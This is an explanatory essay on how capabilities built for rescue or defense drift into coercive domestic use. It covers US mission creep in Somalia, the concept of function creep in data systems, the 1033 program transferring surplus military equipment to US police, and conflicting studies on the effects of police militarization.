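# How tools built for rescue and defense become instruments of domestic force, and what this suggests for AI agents

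## What it means for a capability to drift into coercive use

Governments buy equipment, form units and build databases to save lives or defend a country, and officials sometimes end up using them to search, watch, detain or hurt people. The US relief operation in Somalia is a well-documented example, though it took place abroad. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole, 2005) recounts how American military aircraft began flying in food in August 1992 to relieve a famine caused by drought and armed gangs. In December, US ground troops landed to protect the deliveries. By the following August, a special operations task force of 440 was in the capital, Mogadishu, to capture the militia leader Mohammed Farah Aideed. On 3 October 1993, that hunt led to a battle in which eighteen US soldiers died.

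A capability is anything an institution can act with, such as a vehicle, a trained unit or a database. Its use is coercive when the people who hold it force, threaten, detain, search or watch others to make them comply. That aim matters most for watching, since a drone pilot looking for a lost child also watches people but isn't trying to make them do anything. A capability drifts when a series of institutional decisions moves it from its original, benign purpose to coercive use, even if none of those decisions aimed at that result.

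Somalia fits the second half of that definition well. The president's most senior security advisers did not meet about the country until late November 1992, and by then, on Poole's account, smaller decisions at lower levels had already moved the administration toward intervention. The first half fits less neatly. Nobody had built the US military for famine relief, so the operation drifted rather than the soldiers or their weapons.

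### Mission creep

Mission creep is the gradual widening of an organization's or operation's goals. The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* traces the phrase to a report from Somalia by the journalist Christopher Burns, dated 12 February 1993. Burns wrote that the US-led force had unofficially taken on rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and that officials called this "mission creep." The phrase was therefore first used largely to describe too much help, before the manhunt in Somalia began.

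The turn to force came in June 1993, after Aideed's militia killed twenty-four Pakistani soldiers. UN Security Council Resolution 837 then authorized "all necessary measures" to arrest those responsible. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had advised on the wording but never saw the final text. After the resolution passed, the UN's envoy issued an arrest warrant for Aideed and offered a reward. Powell opposed sending special forces until August, when one mine killed four American soldiers and another wounded four more. He then told the defense secretary that without action "we are going to be nibbled to death". Poole concludes that Powell was reacting to the ambushes and had not reconsidered the policy as a whole.

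Reversing course was also hard. In September the committee of deputies that ran Somalia policy in Washington began to favor a settlement with Aideed, but it adjusted the policy so subtly that people lower down did not recognize a major change, and the hunt for him continued.

That same month General Joseph Hoar, who commanded US forces in the region, warned Powell of a "potential for additional mission creep". Poole is wary of the label because whether a step counted as creep depended on how officials defined the mission at the time, and once Resolution 837 had passed, arresting Aideed arguably was the mission. The same dispute arose a year later in Haiti, where the Clinton administration had sent troops with an assurance that they would stay out of day-to-day policing. The Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994) reported that critics soon said the troops' police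 role exceeded the original scope, while the Pentagon maintained that the operation could not succeed without it. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke, quoted in The Week, thought that people in the Clinton administration used the phrase "only to kill someone else's proposal" and never defined it.

A typology that Adam Siegel published in 1998, which The Week reproduces, is more useful, because it separates changes that the single phrase runs together:

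- Task accretion is the taking on of jobs that the original objective turns out to need.
- Mission shift is what happens when troops take on extra jobs and the mission grows as a result.
- Mission transition means that the objectives change without anyone clearly announcing it.
- Mission leap is an explicit choice to change the mission.

Armed guards for food convoys look like accretion. The hunt for Aideed is harder to classify. The Security Council voted in public, which suggests a leap. But Poole calls the American commitment hasty and finds that the officials who worked out policy mostly discussed short-term tactics without reference to long-term objectives. That looks more like a transition. Real cases will often be mixed like this, with an open decision at one level and very little deliberation at the next.

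### Function creep

Function creep is the equivalent term for systems, especially data systems. It means a gradual and contestable change in what a system is used for. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* gives the familiar example of drivers' licences, which governments introduced for traffic safety and which over time became a standard proof of identity. A Dutch study, *Function creep and privacy*, describes two ways this happens. Someone can add a new function to a system built for another purpose, or link the system or its data to a second system that has a different function. Linking is easier to miss, since the original database may look exactly as it did before.

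Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep," but Koops (2021) reports in *The concept of function creep* that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, and each part of the definition is a condition the change must meet.

"Imperceptibly" qualifies "transformative", so people may see every step of the change and still miss that the steps add up to a different kind of system. Koops describes this as a non-linear change that looks linear. The change need not be secret, and an agency could announce each software update on its website and still meet this condition.

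A change is "transformative" only if it is a change in kind. A register of licensed drivers takes on a new role when banks and police start to treat the licence as an identity card, even if no one has altered a line in the register. Doubling the number of drivers on it would only expand its existing role.

"Contestable" means open to dispute, which is a weaker claim than "wrong". "Therewith" indicates that the change is contestable because its transformative character went unremarked, so the argument that should have come with it has not yet taken place. Koops uses this to separate function creep from innovation, which also brings new functions. With creep, the worry is partly about the new function and partly about the failure to acknowledge that it is a transformation and needs discussion. Koops also notes that "creep" connotes stealth and uncanniness, so anyone who uses the term is already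 criticizing.

Function creep, by this definition, differs from drift in two ways. It applies only to data-processing systems, which leaves out rifles, vehicles and tactical units. It also includes changes toward any kind of use, so a hospital database that ends up serving advertisers is function creep, but involves no coercion. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* reports some technology scholars' observation that creep often runs from a context of care to a context of control. Drift refers only to change in that direction, but it applies to every type of capability.

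*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean a change in a system's orientation while its purpose stays the same. It distinguishes this from function creep, where a system begins to do more than its designers intended. A benefits office, for example, might still administer benefits but lean further toward controlling the people who receive them. The broader sense of drift also covers this case, provided the end point is coercive. The article sensibly suggests comparing a system's profile at successive points in time, because a single snapshot cannot show the direction of change.

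The literature on creep offers weaker evidence of how often any of this happens than its size suggests. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic, found thirty works that raised function creep or mission creep. Their discussions were largely speculative, mostly arguing from older emergencies, such as the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, that the same could happen again. Those precedents are a fair reason to look for creep, but they don't show how often it occurs.

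### The objection that repurposing is normal

*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, argues that function creep is the way algorithmic systems ordinarily operate, because people build them to be repurposed. A model that recognizes tents in satellite images can estimate the population of a refugee camp, and nothing in the model restricts who may use that estimate. The usual account of function creep instead treats a change of use as an exception in a system that otherwise does what its designers specified. Kornweitz argues that people who call it an anomaly are claiming a control over these systems that nobody has.

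Kornweitz's main example goes further, because the system itself did not change. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, and local partners in conflict areas help to collect it. When the agency announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety, because the Assad government might now suspect them of supplying data to the Americans. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to the recipients' data, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put the workers at risk.

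The objection is strong against anyone who claims to be surprised by a new use, since an agency that buys a flexible system knows, or ought to know, that others will find further uses for it. It is weaker against the concept itself. A system's flexibility does not explain who gave it a new function or whether anyone discussed the change first, and Koops's definition is about that discussion. The objection also applies less well to hardware, because an armored vehicle has far fewer possible functions than a database.

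Accounts of repurposing also risk making it sound automatic. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, describes a persistent belief that surveillance technologies spread through society by a logic of their own. It contrasts this belief with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who explain surveillance creep by the creativity of users. On that view, flexible tools make repurposing possible, but particular people do it, so it is worth finding out who they were.

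Kornweitz's more lasting point may be that whoever already has power over a system usually decides what counts as its correct use. A food agency, a host government and a refugee may each define the system's purpose differently.

### Dual use, abuse and open decisions

Several things resemble drift but call for different responses. One is planned dual use. Dual-use technology suits both military and civilian purposes, and a buyer may want both from the start. If a county's budget says it wants a helicopter for mountain rescue and for pursuing suspects, using the helicopter to pursue a suspect is not drift. The evidence to look for is the buyer's records from before the purchase. Surplus equipment is harder to classify. The 1033 program gives excess US military property to police, usually for the cost of shipping, so equipment built for war goes to agencies that want it for law enforcement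 from the first day.

Drift differs from abuse by a single official. A clerk who looks up a former partner in a police database is breaking the rules, and the remedy is to discipline the clerk and audit the searches. Under drift, the clerk is following the current rules, so there is no one to discipline. Abuse can become drift if supervisors learn of a forbidden practice, leave it alone and later write it into policy.

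Drift is hardest to distinguish from an open democratic decision. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes US prescription-monitoring databases as healthcare tools that state laws later opened to the police, expressly and in public. In many places they now serve criminal investigations. The article calls this function creep because lawmakers redefined the permitted uses step by step. That is doubtful under Koops's definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible, since a legislature that says it is giving police a new power, hears the objections and votes is acting openly. The change is drift if the people deciding did not treat the coercive use as a new purpose and debate it as one. A series of public amendments would therefore still be drift if each was presented as a technical adjustment.

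### Five questions to ask of any case

We can compare cases as different as a rifle and a tax file by asking the same questions about each: what it was built or bought for, who holds it now, under what authority they use it, against whom, and with how much force. In Somalia, the answers changed considerably within a year, while officials still described a single operation.

| Question | August 1992 | September 1993 |
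|---|---|---|
| Built for what? | An airlift of relief supplies | A special operations task force to capture Aideed |
| Who holds it? | The US military | The US military, alongside a UN force |
| Under what authority? | President Bush's decision to step up aid | Resolution 837 and the defense secretary's approval |
| Against whom? | No one | Aideed and his lieutenants |
| With what force? | None | Armed raids to seize people |

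The question about authority usually takes the most work, since the answer may be a statute, an internal policy or only a habit. The question about who holds the capability is easy to skip but shouldn't be. In the Syrian case, a new partner changed the risk before anyone had used the data in a new way. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes a similar list for courts reviewing the repurposing of city data systems. Judges would consider the original legal basis, the nature of the new use, whether a statute authorizes it, the limits on access and retention, the effect on rights, and oversight. That list is better on safeguards, but it has no separate entry for physical force. The omission is understandable for data systems but would be a serious gap for a robot or a tactical unit.

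None of these answers settles whether a new use is wrong. The soldiers who landed in Somalia in December 1992 brought coercion into what had been an airlift, suppressing the gangs and making the factions put heavy weapons into storage sites. This seems to have been justified. By the time the UN took over in May 1993, Poole writes, food was flowing and starvation had practically ceased. The later hunt for Aideed has far fewer defenders, but the objections to it are its poor prospects and the deaths it caused, and they would be just as strong if the hunt had been planned from the beginning. A use can also be wrong without any drift, as when an agency buys a weapon for repression and uses it as intended.

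New uses can also be benign. Phone companies did not collect call records to study disease, so *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* counts public health research on those records as function creep. The article also cites experts who think governments are very likely to repurpose such work to predict, track and prevent unwanted migration. Both uses would be function creep, but only migration control would be drift into coercive use. Whether that control was justified would still depend on the authority behind it, the people it targeted and what officials did to them.

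## How surplus military equipment reaches the police

The Defense Logistics Agency disposes of property the US armed forces no longer want. Its Law Enforcement Support Office runs the 1033 program, which transfers such property to police. Governors' appointees, town councils and police chiefs also make some of the decisions about these transfers.

The Peacekeeper is a lightly armored carrier from the 1980s, built on a pickup truck frame to carry a driver and three gunners into combat zones. The town council of Brunswick, Maine, voted 8–1 to accept one that the Defense Department donated in 2015, the Press Herald reported. The chairwoman cast the only vote against, noting that the county sheriff already had a Peacekeeper. By November 2026 the Waterville police had the vehicle for their Critical Response Team, according to The Maine Monitor's *Waterville acquires armored Peacekeeper*.

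### From the excess list to a police garage

When a military unit turns in something it doesn't need, the Defense Logistics Agency offers it to other users over 42 days. According to *Excess Personal Property* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, other military units and a group of "special programs", including 1033, have first claim. Federal civilian agencies come next, then state governments and other public bodies, and whatever is left is sold to the public or scrapped. Through 1033, a small police department can therefore claim a bulldozer before most federal civilian agencies can. In 2013 and 2014, 150 police agencies obtained 285 pieces of earth-moving equipment, while at least nine federal agencies were buying the same kind of equipment. The auditors could not show that any particular machine would have met a federal need, but they thought it possible.

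Each police department names employees, called screeners, to search the list online. *Surplus equipment deployed by DLA in Texas flood response* (Joy, 2025) describes an assistant police chief in San Angelo, Texas, who does this alongside running investigations. The screener requests an item and explains in writing how the department will use it. Because requests start with someone browsing free goods, departments probably sometimes find an item before they see a need for it.

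The request goes first to a state coordinator appointed by the governor, then to the federal office, which relies on the coordinator to judge whether the request suits the department's size and mission, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*. The Missouri Department of Public Safety's *State Plan of Operation* (2025), the agreement that police in that state sign, generally limits departments to one firearm of each type per officer, one Humvee for every three officers and one robot for every ten. The limit for mine-resistant and other armored vehicles is two per agency, whatever the agency's size. A department with one full-time officer could therefore hold two in principle, though the coordinator should reject unreasonable requests.

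Federal officials have doubts about how well they can enforce these limits. In February 2026 the program office asked for a system to prevent over-allocation. Its request, DPAS's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), attributed the problem to poor visibility of past and current transfers.

Brunswick's council voted on its Peacekeeper, and since November 2015 federal law has required some local authorization of this kind for controlled property. Controlled property means military items, such as rifles, night-vision equipment and armored vehicles, that stay subject to special tracking and return rules. The department must also certify each year that it has published rules for using these items and trains its staff. Some cities and states go further, with their own approval laws. The item is free, but the department pays for its shipping, storage, repairs and eventual return.

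Departments count all their program property once a year, the state reviews at least 8% of participating agencies annually, and federal staff visit each state every two years. But the Missouri agreement doesn't require state reviews to check how a department has used its equipment. At a minimum, a review must cover the signed agreement, the application, a physical count and the custody paperwork. The state does certify each year that the property "is utilized", but a truck used for weekly drug raids would meet that requirement as easily as one used in floods.

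When a department no longer has a legitimate law enforcement use for a controlled item, it must pass the item to another participating agency or return it to the military. The Peacekeeper went from Brunswick to another participating agency, so it remained in police hands.

### What a free vehicle does to demand

It is much easier to persuade a council to accept a free armored vehicle than to buy one, because the council doesn't have to weigh it against a fire engine or a new school roof. It only has to decide whether the vehicle is worth having and whether it can afford the running costs.

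The larger expense may come later, when the vehicle needs replacing. By early 2024 Brunswick's Peacekeeper had needed towing twice in a year and had been out of service for more than two months. The Press Herald (2024) reported that the police chief, Scott Stewart, asked the council for $380,000 to replace it with a BearCat, an armored truck that Lenco makes for police. When the council decided on the request later that year, Stewart said its decision would give the department's Special Response Team the resources it needs. By then the police had had an armored vehicle on loan for nine years, and the question was whether to replace it.

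The tactical team in Southampton, New York, relied on a 1982 Peacekeeper armored vehicle that Suffolk County had used for years and then passed down. Wright (2025) reported in *Southampton Chief Defends Decision To Purchase New Armored Vehicle for Town Police* that the town supervisor's 2026 budget set aside up to $400,000 for a BearCat. In Davis, California, the council voted to return a mine-resistant vehicle that the police had obtained in 2014. The police later proposed buying a different armored vehicle, and the official who presented the plan said the vehicle looked like an Amazon Prime delivery truck, according to The California Aggie.

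Three towns that made the local news can't show how common this is, and many departments may have bought a BearCat without ever owning surplus. Still, the three cases suggest that a free vehicle can save a department money and also let it build a team and a routine around armor before anyone has had to pay for a vehicle.

A use-or-return rule would also drive demand. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Memorandum of Agreement* (2018), a 2013 text posted online five years later, required departments to put property into use within a year of receiving it and to keep using it for at least another year. Otherwise they had to transfer or return it at their own expense. The rule sensibly discouraged hoarding. But floods and sieges are unpredictable, so a chief whose armored truck was still idle in the eleventh month had a reason to find ordinary work for it. This is a deduction from the wording,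 and showing how many chiefs behaved that way would require deployment records.

The one-year deadline seems to have been dropped. Missouri's current agreement, which federal staff stamped in December 2025, doesn't include it, though it does require departments to certify use every year and give up property that has no legitimate purpose. State agreements mirror the federal one, so the deadline has probably disappeared elsewhere too. States can also add their own requirements. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *State Plan of Operation* (2022) requires a screener to attend a free training class before the state will approve a department's requests.

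### The purposes named in the law

Section 2576a of title 10 of the US Code governs the program. It followed an earlier, temporary law, and Congress has twice added to its list of purposes since enacting it.

| Date | Purposes named |
|---|---|
| November 1989 (section 1208, the temporary law) | Counterdrug work |
| 23 September 1996 (section 1033, which created 2576a) | Law enforcement, "including" counterdrug and counterterrorism work |
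| 25 November 2015 | Border security added |
| 1 January 2021 | Disaster-related emergency preparedness added |

The original text of the U.S. Code's *Excess personal property* (1996) let the military transfer anything suitable for law enforcement activities, and the word "including" introduced drugs and terrorism only as examples. Applications for those two purposes got preference, but others were still eligible. The largest expansion therefore came in 1996, when Congress extended the transfers from counterdrug work to law enforcement in general. Additions since then have mostly changed which applications get preference.

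The rescue purpose in the 2021 amendment described an existing use of surplus equipment. The Defense Logistics Agency defines law enforcement activities as anything done by agencies whose main function is enforcing the law and whose officers can make arrests. Under that definition, police departments that rescued people from floodwater were already eligible, and Texas police were using surplus vehicles for this in 2017.

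Under the current U.S. Code's *Excess personal property*, applications for disaster vehicles, such as high-water rescue trucks, should receive "the highest preference", so a police chief who wants a high-clearance truck for several reasons now has an incentive to mention floods first. The preference depends on the use stated in the application, and the statute does not limit the truck to that use afterwards. Later using the truck to carry officers to a raid would be legal, but it would be drift. Audits that count property will not reveal how often this happens.

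Fire services have a separate statute, section 2576b, which Congress passed in October 2000. It covers excess property suitable for fire and emergency medical services, on the same price and condition terms as the police statute. Since 2004, it has required the Secretary of Defense to transfer suitable property to firefighting agencies (the Secretary "shall" do so), whereas transfers to police are discretionary ("may"). The fire statute also has no requirements for local authorization, published rules or training in constitutional rights, presumably because equipment such as a water tanker rarely calls for them. The Defense Logistics Agency gives the example of a volunteer fire department in Pecan Grove, Texas, that painted a military cargo truck red and fitted it with a water tank.

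So a route for rescue equipment had existed for two decades before Congress added disasters to the police statute. The police route still has a purpose in places where the police carry out water rescues, but the existence of the earlier route weakens the idea that surplus rescue vehicles had to go through police departments. Since August 2025, as described below, police requests have ranked ahead of those from fire departments.

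### How much equipment has moved

The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information* puts the total value of transfers since the program began at more than $8.4 billion. Annual transfers have varied widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Authorities to Obtain DOD Personal Property* (2020) lists $498 million for fiscal year 2011, a peak of $872 million in 2014 and $276 million in 2018. Transfers in fiscal year 2025 were $164 million, the lowest of these figures, although the administration ordered an increase that year.

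These totals record what the military originally paid, sometimes decades ago, so a worn-out truck counts at its price when new. The older figures are also inconsistent. The cumulative total in the Congressional Research Service's table rises by $1.5 billion between 2011 and 2012, a year in which the table shows only $546 million of transfers. The yearly amount depends on what the armed forces discard as well as on what the police want, so a fall from 2014 to 2025 is weak evidence that police demand has fallen.

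Most of the property transferred to police is ordinary. In 2019, 92% of it was non-controlled, meaning goods that the agency would sell to the public, such as office furniture, first aid kits, sleeping bags and computers. GAO's list for 2013 and 2014 also includes kitchen appliances and musical instruments. According to one agency account, small arms normally make up about 5% of the property. According to another, they have made up less than 2% since the program began. Tactical vehicles are below 1% in both. These percentages appear to be shares of items, in which case a mine-resistant truck counts the same as a filing cabinet. They show that the program doesn't ship only weapons, but they are a poor measure of how much force it makes available. About 40,000 small arms from the program are now in police armories.

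The agency reported around 6,300 participating law enforcement agencies in February 2025, and more than 8,800 have enrolled at some point. Its public inventory mainly lists controlled property, because ordinary goods are removed once the police own them.

### Buying new equipment through the 1122 program

Police can also use the military's buying power to get new equipment. The 1122 program, which the Army manages, lets state and local governments buy through federal channels at federal prices. Congress created it for counterdrug work in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. The act for fiscal year 2009 added homeland security and emergency response, an expansion much like that of the surplus program.

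No central public record lists what police buy this way. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, a nonprofit that wants the program abolished, filed dozens of records requests with state and local governments and published the results in October 2025. The Intercept's *An Obscure Military Program Helps Local Cops Buy Armored Cars and Spyware* summarizes them. The group traced $127 million in purchases, at an average discount of about 20%. Sixteen BearCats accounted for 4.8% of the spending, surveillance equipment and software for 6.4%, and weapons or riot gear for 5%. Individual purchases included a $428,000 thermal imaging system and a $1.5 million surveillance software license for the Texas state police's intelligence and counterterrorism unit. Many other purchases were police cruisers, radios and uniforms.

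The group's co-founder, Lillian Mauldin, guesses that the real total is above $500 million, which is possible because few of the governments replied. The percentages are also uncertain, because the agencies that answered may not be typical. The BearCat figure is plausible, since it works out at about $380,000 per vehicle, the same as the price in Brunswick.

A 20% discount probably affects demand much less than a free transfer does, because the town still has to find most of the money and its council will usually want a reason for spending $300,000. The 1122 program's weakness is oversight. The public can look up which department holds a surplus armored truck but has no comparable way to look up who bought a new one at a discount.

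### The executive orders, and the rules in 2026

Presidents have changed the surplus program's rules five times since 2015. The first order followed the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, when images of police in battle gear drew national attention to the program.

| Order | Main changes to the surplus program |
|---|---|
| 13688, January 2015 (Obama) | Prohibited tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and several other items, and led to tighter controls on the rest |
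| 13809, August 2017 (Trump) | Revoked the 2015 order and made tracked vehicles and bayonets available again |
| 14074, May 2022 (Biden) | Prohibited silencers, restricted armored and other noncommercial vehicles to listed emergencies, and required more public notice |
| 14148, January 2025 (Trump) | Revoked the 2022 order, so that its restrictions ended on 5 February |
| 14288, April 2025 (Trump) | Directed officials to increase the supply of excess military equipment to local police |

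The prohibitions removed less equipment than the debate over them might suggest. Under the 2015 order, the Defense Logistics Agency recalled 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. The agency had stopped issuing grenade launchers in 1999, and its policy already barred most of the other items on the list. Police kept wheeled vehicles such as the Peacekeeper. The 2022 order led to the return of 240 silencers.

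The 2022 rule required a department that wanted an armored vehicle to certify that it would use it only for disasters, active shooters, hostage-takings, search and rescue, or terrorism. This limited what police could do with the vehicle, whereas the statute only gives priority to applications that cite an emergency purpose. The federal office put the order into effect by amending its agreements. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Wisconsin SPO Addendum 2022* (2022) gave departments until 1 January 2023 to sign or lose access to controlled property. The restriction lasted just over two years.

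Restrictions that Congress wrote into the statute have lasted longer than those imposed by executive order. The requirements for local authorization, published rules and a public inventory date from November 2015 and survived when the order that inspired them was revoked. The 2021 amendment banned transfers to police of bayonets, most grenades, weaponized drones and weaponized tracked combat vehicles. When it took effect, five agencies still held a total of 63 bayonets, which the military recalled.

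Order 14288 gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense 90 days to increase the supply of surplus. Joy (2026), in *Removing roadblocks*, describes three changes that followed:

- In August 2025 the agency put police requests ahead of those from its other special programs, which include the fire services program and one that gives computers to schools. Military units still come first.
- In October 2025 police began to receive immediate ownership of ordinary commercial goods, which the agency had previously kept on its books for a year.
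- In March 2026 the agency began to give police ownership of small arms, starting with two weapons for a sheriff's office in Michigan.

The third change, which gives departments ownership of rifles and pistols that were previously on loan, could matter most. Larry Goerge, Michigan's coordinator, welcomes the end of the paperwork, since departments no longer need to report damaged or modified weapons. But the 2016 recalls were possible because the military still owned the equipment. Once a department owns its rifles, a future president who wants them back would presumably need another legal basis or have to buy them. The change is still at the pilot stage in Michigan, and under Missouri's December 2025 agreement, the Defense Department still owns controlled property permanently.

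The agency also wants more police departments to join. At its annual seminar in May 2026, a senior official said expanding participation was an aim for the coming year (Joy, 2026, *36 states attend LESO seminar in Battle Creek*).

### The case police make for the equipment

Police chiefs usually defend the equipment by pointing to emergencies in which ordinary vehicles are useless or dangerous. Floods are the best-documented example. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, the Texas Rangers reported on 27 August 2017, during Hurricane Harvey, that a mine-resistant vehicle had helped rescue 183 people. These vehicles stand high off the ground, which helps in deep water. In July 2025, San Angelo police used high-clearance surplus vehicles in water rescues when the city had a record 15 inches of rain.

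The accounts come from the agency that runs the program, and "played a part" leaves open how many people a boat or a fire department's truck would have reached anyway. That isn't a good reason to dismiss them, because a department in a flood uses what it has. They support giving police tall trucks, but they are a weaker argument for armor and no argument for rifles.

The argument for armored vehicles is that they let officers approach someone who is shooting, or move bystanders and wounded people out of range, with less risk to themselves. Few opponents reject this outright. The 2022 order, the strictest of the five on vehicles, still allowed armored vehicles for active shooters and hostage-takings. Police in Davis later told the public that much of the opposition there in 2014 had been to the type of vehicle, and that people were more willing to accept that officers might need protection.

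In Brunswick, Chief Stewart gave a broader defense, acknowledging the objections and saying that a police chief's job was to do what is best for public safety. That principle is hard to dispute, but researchers who have compared departments disagree about whether the equipment makes the public or the police safer.

Even if the emergency argument is right, it only justifies having a vehicle available for a few days a year. It doesn't explain why a small town needs its own, which was the chairwoman's objection in Brunswick, where the sheriff already had one. Sharing would be cheaper and would leave fewer armored trucks idle between emergencies. The terms allow one participating department to lend equipment temporarily to another with the state coordinator's approval. But a department has little financial reason to borrow while it can get its own vehicle for the cost of shipping.

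## Whether military equipment changes what police do

A police department that accepts an armored truck for sieges may also start using it for routine work, because it is available, officers have trained with it, and it cost the town very little. If this happens often, surplus transfers change what police do without anyone deciding on the change. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing places that received more equipment with places that received less. Their results conflict, largely because most of them used records that did not show which departments held which equipment.

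### Why having a tool might lead to using it

Abraham Maslow argued in 1966 that people who have a certain tool tend to use it even on problems that call for a different one. Psychologists call this the law of the instrument. Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues applied the idea to the police in *Militarization and police violence* (2017). They argue that new equipment brings military-style training, which encourages departments to form elite units, and that these units become more willing to take on risky operations. They add that many departments first raided low-level offenders for practice and later made such raids normal policy.

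Their argument builds on Kraska (2007), in *Militarization and Policing*. Kraska defines militarism as the belief that force and the threat of violence are the best way to solve problems, and militarization as putting that belief into practice. A police force can militarize along four dimensions:

- The material dimension covers weapons, vehicles and advanced technology.
- The cultural dimension covers martial language, appearance, beliefs and values.
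- The organizational dimension covers arrangements such as command centers and elite squads modeled on special forces.
- The operational dimension covers military patterns of activity, for example in gathering intelligence or handling high-risk situations.

Police forces have always been military to some degree, so Kraska treats each dimension as a scale and asks how far along it a department is and which way it is moving. The 1033 program directly changes only the material dimension, and often doesn't change even that, because most of what it ships is ordinary goods. Delehanty and colleagues claim that a change in equipment leads to changes in the other three dimensions, which is the claim that needs evidence.

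Lawson (2019), in *Police Militarization and the Use of Lethal Force*, explains the link differently. In any encounter, an officer considers a range of responses acceptable, somewhere between doing nothing and killing the suspect. In a militarized department, that range or the officer's preferred response within it shifts toward violence. Officers usually escalate from their first response rather than step down from it, so those who start more violently reach lethal force sooner. Lawson uses equipment as a measurable sign of a department's mentality and does not claim that the equipment causes the shift. He allows that the mentality may drive requests for equipment, or that something else may drive both.

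Taking military equipment back from police departments should make them less violent if the equipment changed how they behave, but it may change very little if the departments that asked for more equipment were already aggressive.

### The studies that found more killings

Delehanty and colleagues used county data from 2006 to 2014 for Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the only states for which they could get data from Fatal Encounters, a partly crowdsourced database of deaths involving the police. They compared the number of people police killed in each county and year with the value of the surplus military equipment departments there had received the year before. They controlled for population, income, the size of the Black population, violent crime and drug use. Their model predicts 0.287 killings a year in a county that received nothing and 0.656 in a county that received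 the most, an increase of about 129%.

That figure compares the two extremes. The model uses the logarithm of the dollar value, so each doubling of the value goes with only about 4% more killings. If the model counts zero dollars as one dollar, a common workaround because zero has no logarithm, then a county's first $1,000 of surplus raises its expected killings by 46%, whatever the goods are. This seems too large to be an effect of the equipment. More likely, counties whose police claim surplus differ in other ways from counties whose police don't.

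Police who expect violence might request more equipment, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the paper also tests two other outcomes. The first is the change in killings from year to year, where the result was weaker (p = 0.082). The second is the number of dogs police killed, on the reasoning that no department requests military equipment to deal with dogs. Predicted dog deaths rose from 0.009 to 0.161 a year between the lowest and highest levels of equipment. The dog result does not rule out the first explanation, because a department that plans more drug raids on homes would both request more equipment and meet more dogs. The paper calls its analysis "relatively preliminary".

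Lawson's study used data on individual police agencies instead of counties. It covered all fifty states from the last quarter of 2014 to the last quarter of 2016, and each of its 11,848 observations was one agency in one quarter. Agencies whose military equipment was worth more in total killed more people in the following quarter, after controls for population, poverty, race, violent crime and police budgets. The model predicts one death a quarter for an agency with about $3.75 million of equipment, two at $5 million and four at $7.5 million.

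Lawson notes that $4 million in equipment is at about the 99.5th percentile, and the sample average was about $64,000. The regression coefficient also implies a much smaller increase, roughly 8% more deaths for each extra million dollars. The steep rise in predicted deaths therefore probably reflects other features of the agencies with the most equipment, such as the size of the cities they police.

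### The studies that found less crime

Two papers in the August 2017 issue of an economics journal reached much more favorable conclusions. Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, studied county crime rates from 2006 to 2012. They found no relationship when they simply compared equipment with crime, but police may ask for more equipment where crime is rising, which could hide any benefit.

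To deal with this, the study used changes in US military spending, which do not depend on crime in any particular county. When the armed forces spend heavily, they later have more surplus to discard, and counties that claim surplus nearly every year should receive more of it than counties that rarely do. If crime then falls further in the frequent claimants, the equipment is a plausible cause. This inference could be wrong if frequent and occasional claimants differ in some other way that happens to follow military spending. The result held under several checks, including allowing for separate crime trends in each county.

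They estimated that 10% more equipment, by value, led to 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people, or 0.24% of the average crime rate. The effect is small, but they estimated that an extra $5,800 of equipment in a county brought a benefit of roughly $112,000. Arrest rates did not rise, so they concluded that the equipment worked mainly by deterring criminals who saw it.

One of their results fits poorly with this explanation. When they divided the equipment into types, the largest effect came from a leftover category that included office supplies, furniture and plumbing items, and it is hard to see how these would deter car theft. They suggest that better office equipment and computers may have freed officers for patrols. That is possible, but the benefit would then have little to do with military equipment. Their method also predicted transfers of weapons poorly, so the study provides little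 evidence on the effect of rifles.

*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017) looked specifically at tactical weapons, optics and vehicles. It combined county data with hand-collected citizen complaints, and used differences in what was available and what it cost departments to obtain to estimate the equipment's effects. It found fewer complaints, fewer assaults on officers, more drug arrests and no increase in offender deaths. Bove and Gavrilova report that both papers found falls in robberies, assaults and vehicle thefts, with larger falls in *Peacekeeping Force*.

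The Justice Department soon used both papers in a background brief for President Trump's plan to restore the equipment that the 2015 order had prohibited, according to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering Police Militarization* (2017). When Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the change at a police conference in August, he said studies had shown that the equipment reduced crime, assaults on officers and complaints against them.

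Sessions described the findings accurately but left out the researchers' cautions. Mccoy (2017), in *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive*, reported that week that Harris had told the University of Tennessee's press office the paper was "not a referendum on police militarization". Harris said the team had used the best available data, which was sometimes "quite limited", and called for more oversight and standardized reporting.

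### What the equipment records left out

Both economics papers relied on a severely limited source, a list that the federal government released in 2014 after a request from National Public Radio. As Ayse Eldes and Kenneth Lowande explained in Good Authority (2020), the list showed only what police had on hand in 2014, with shipping dates. Researchers had used it to reconstruct each area's equipment year by year, but it did not record which items police had returned, destroyed or passed to other departments.

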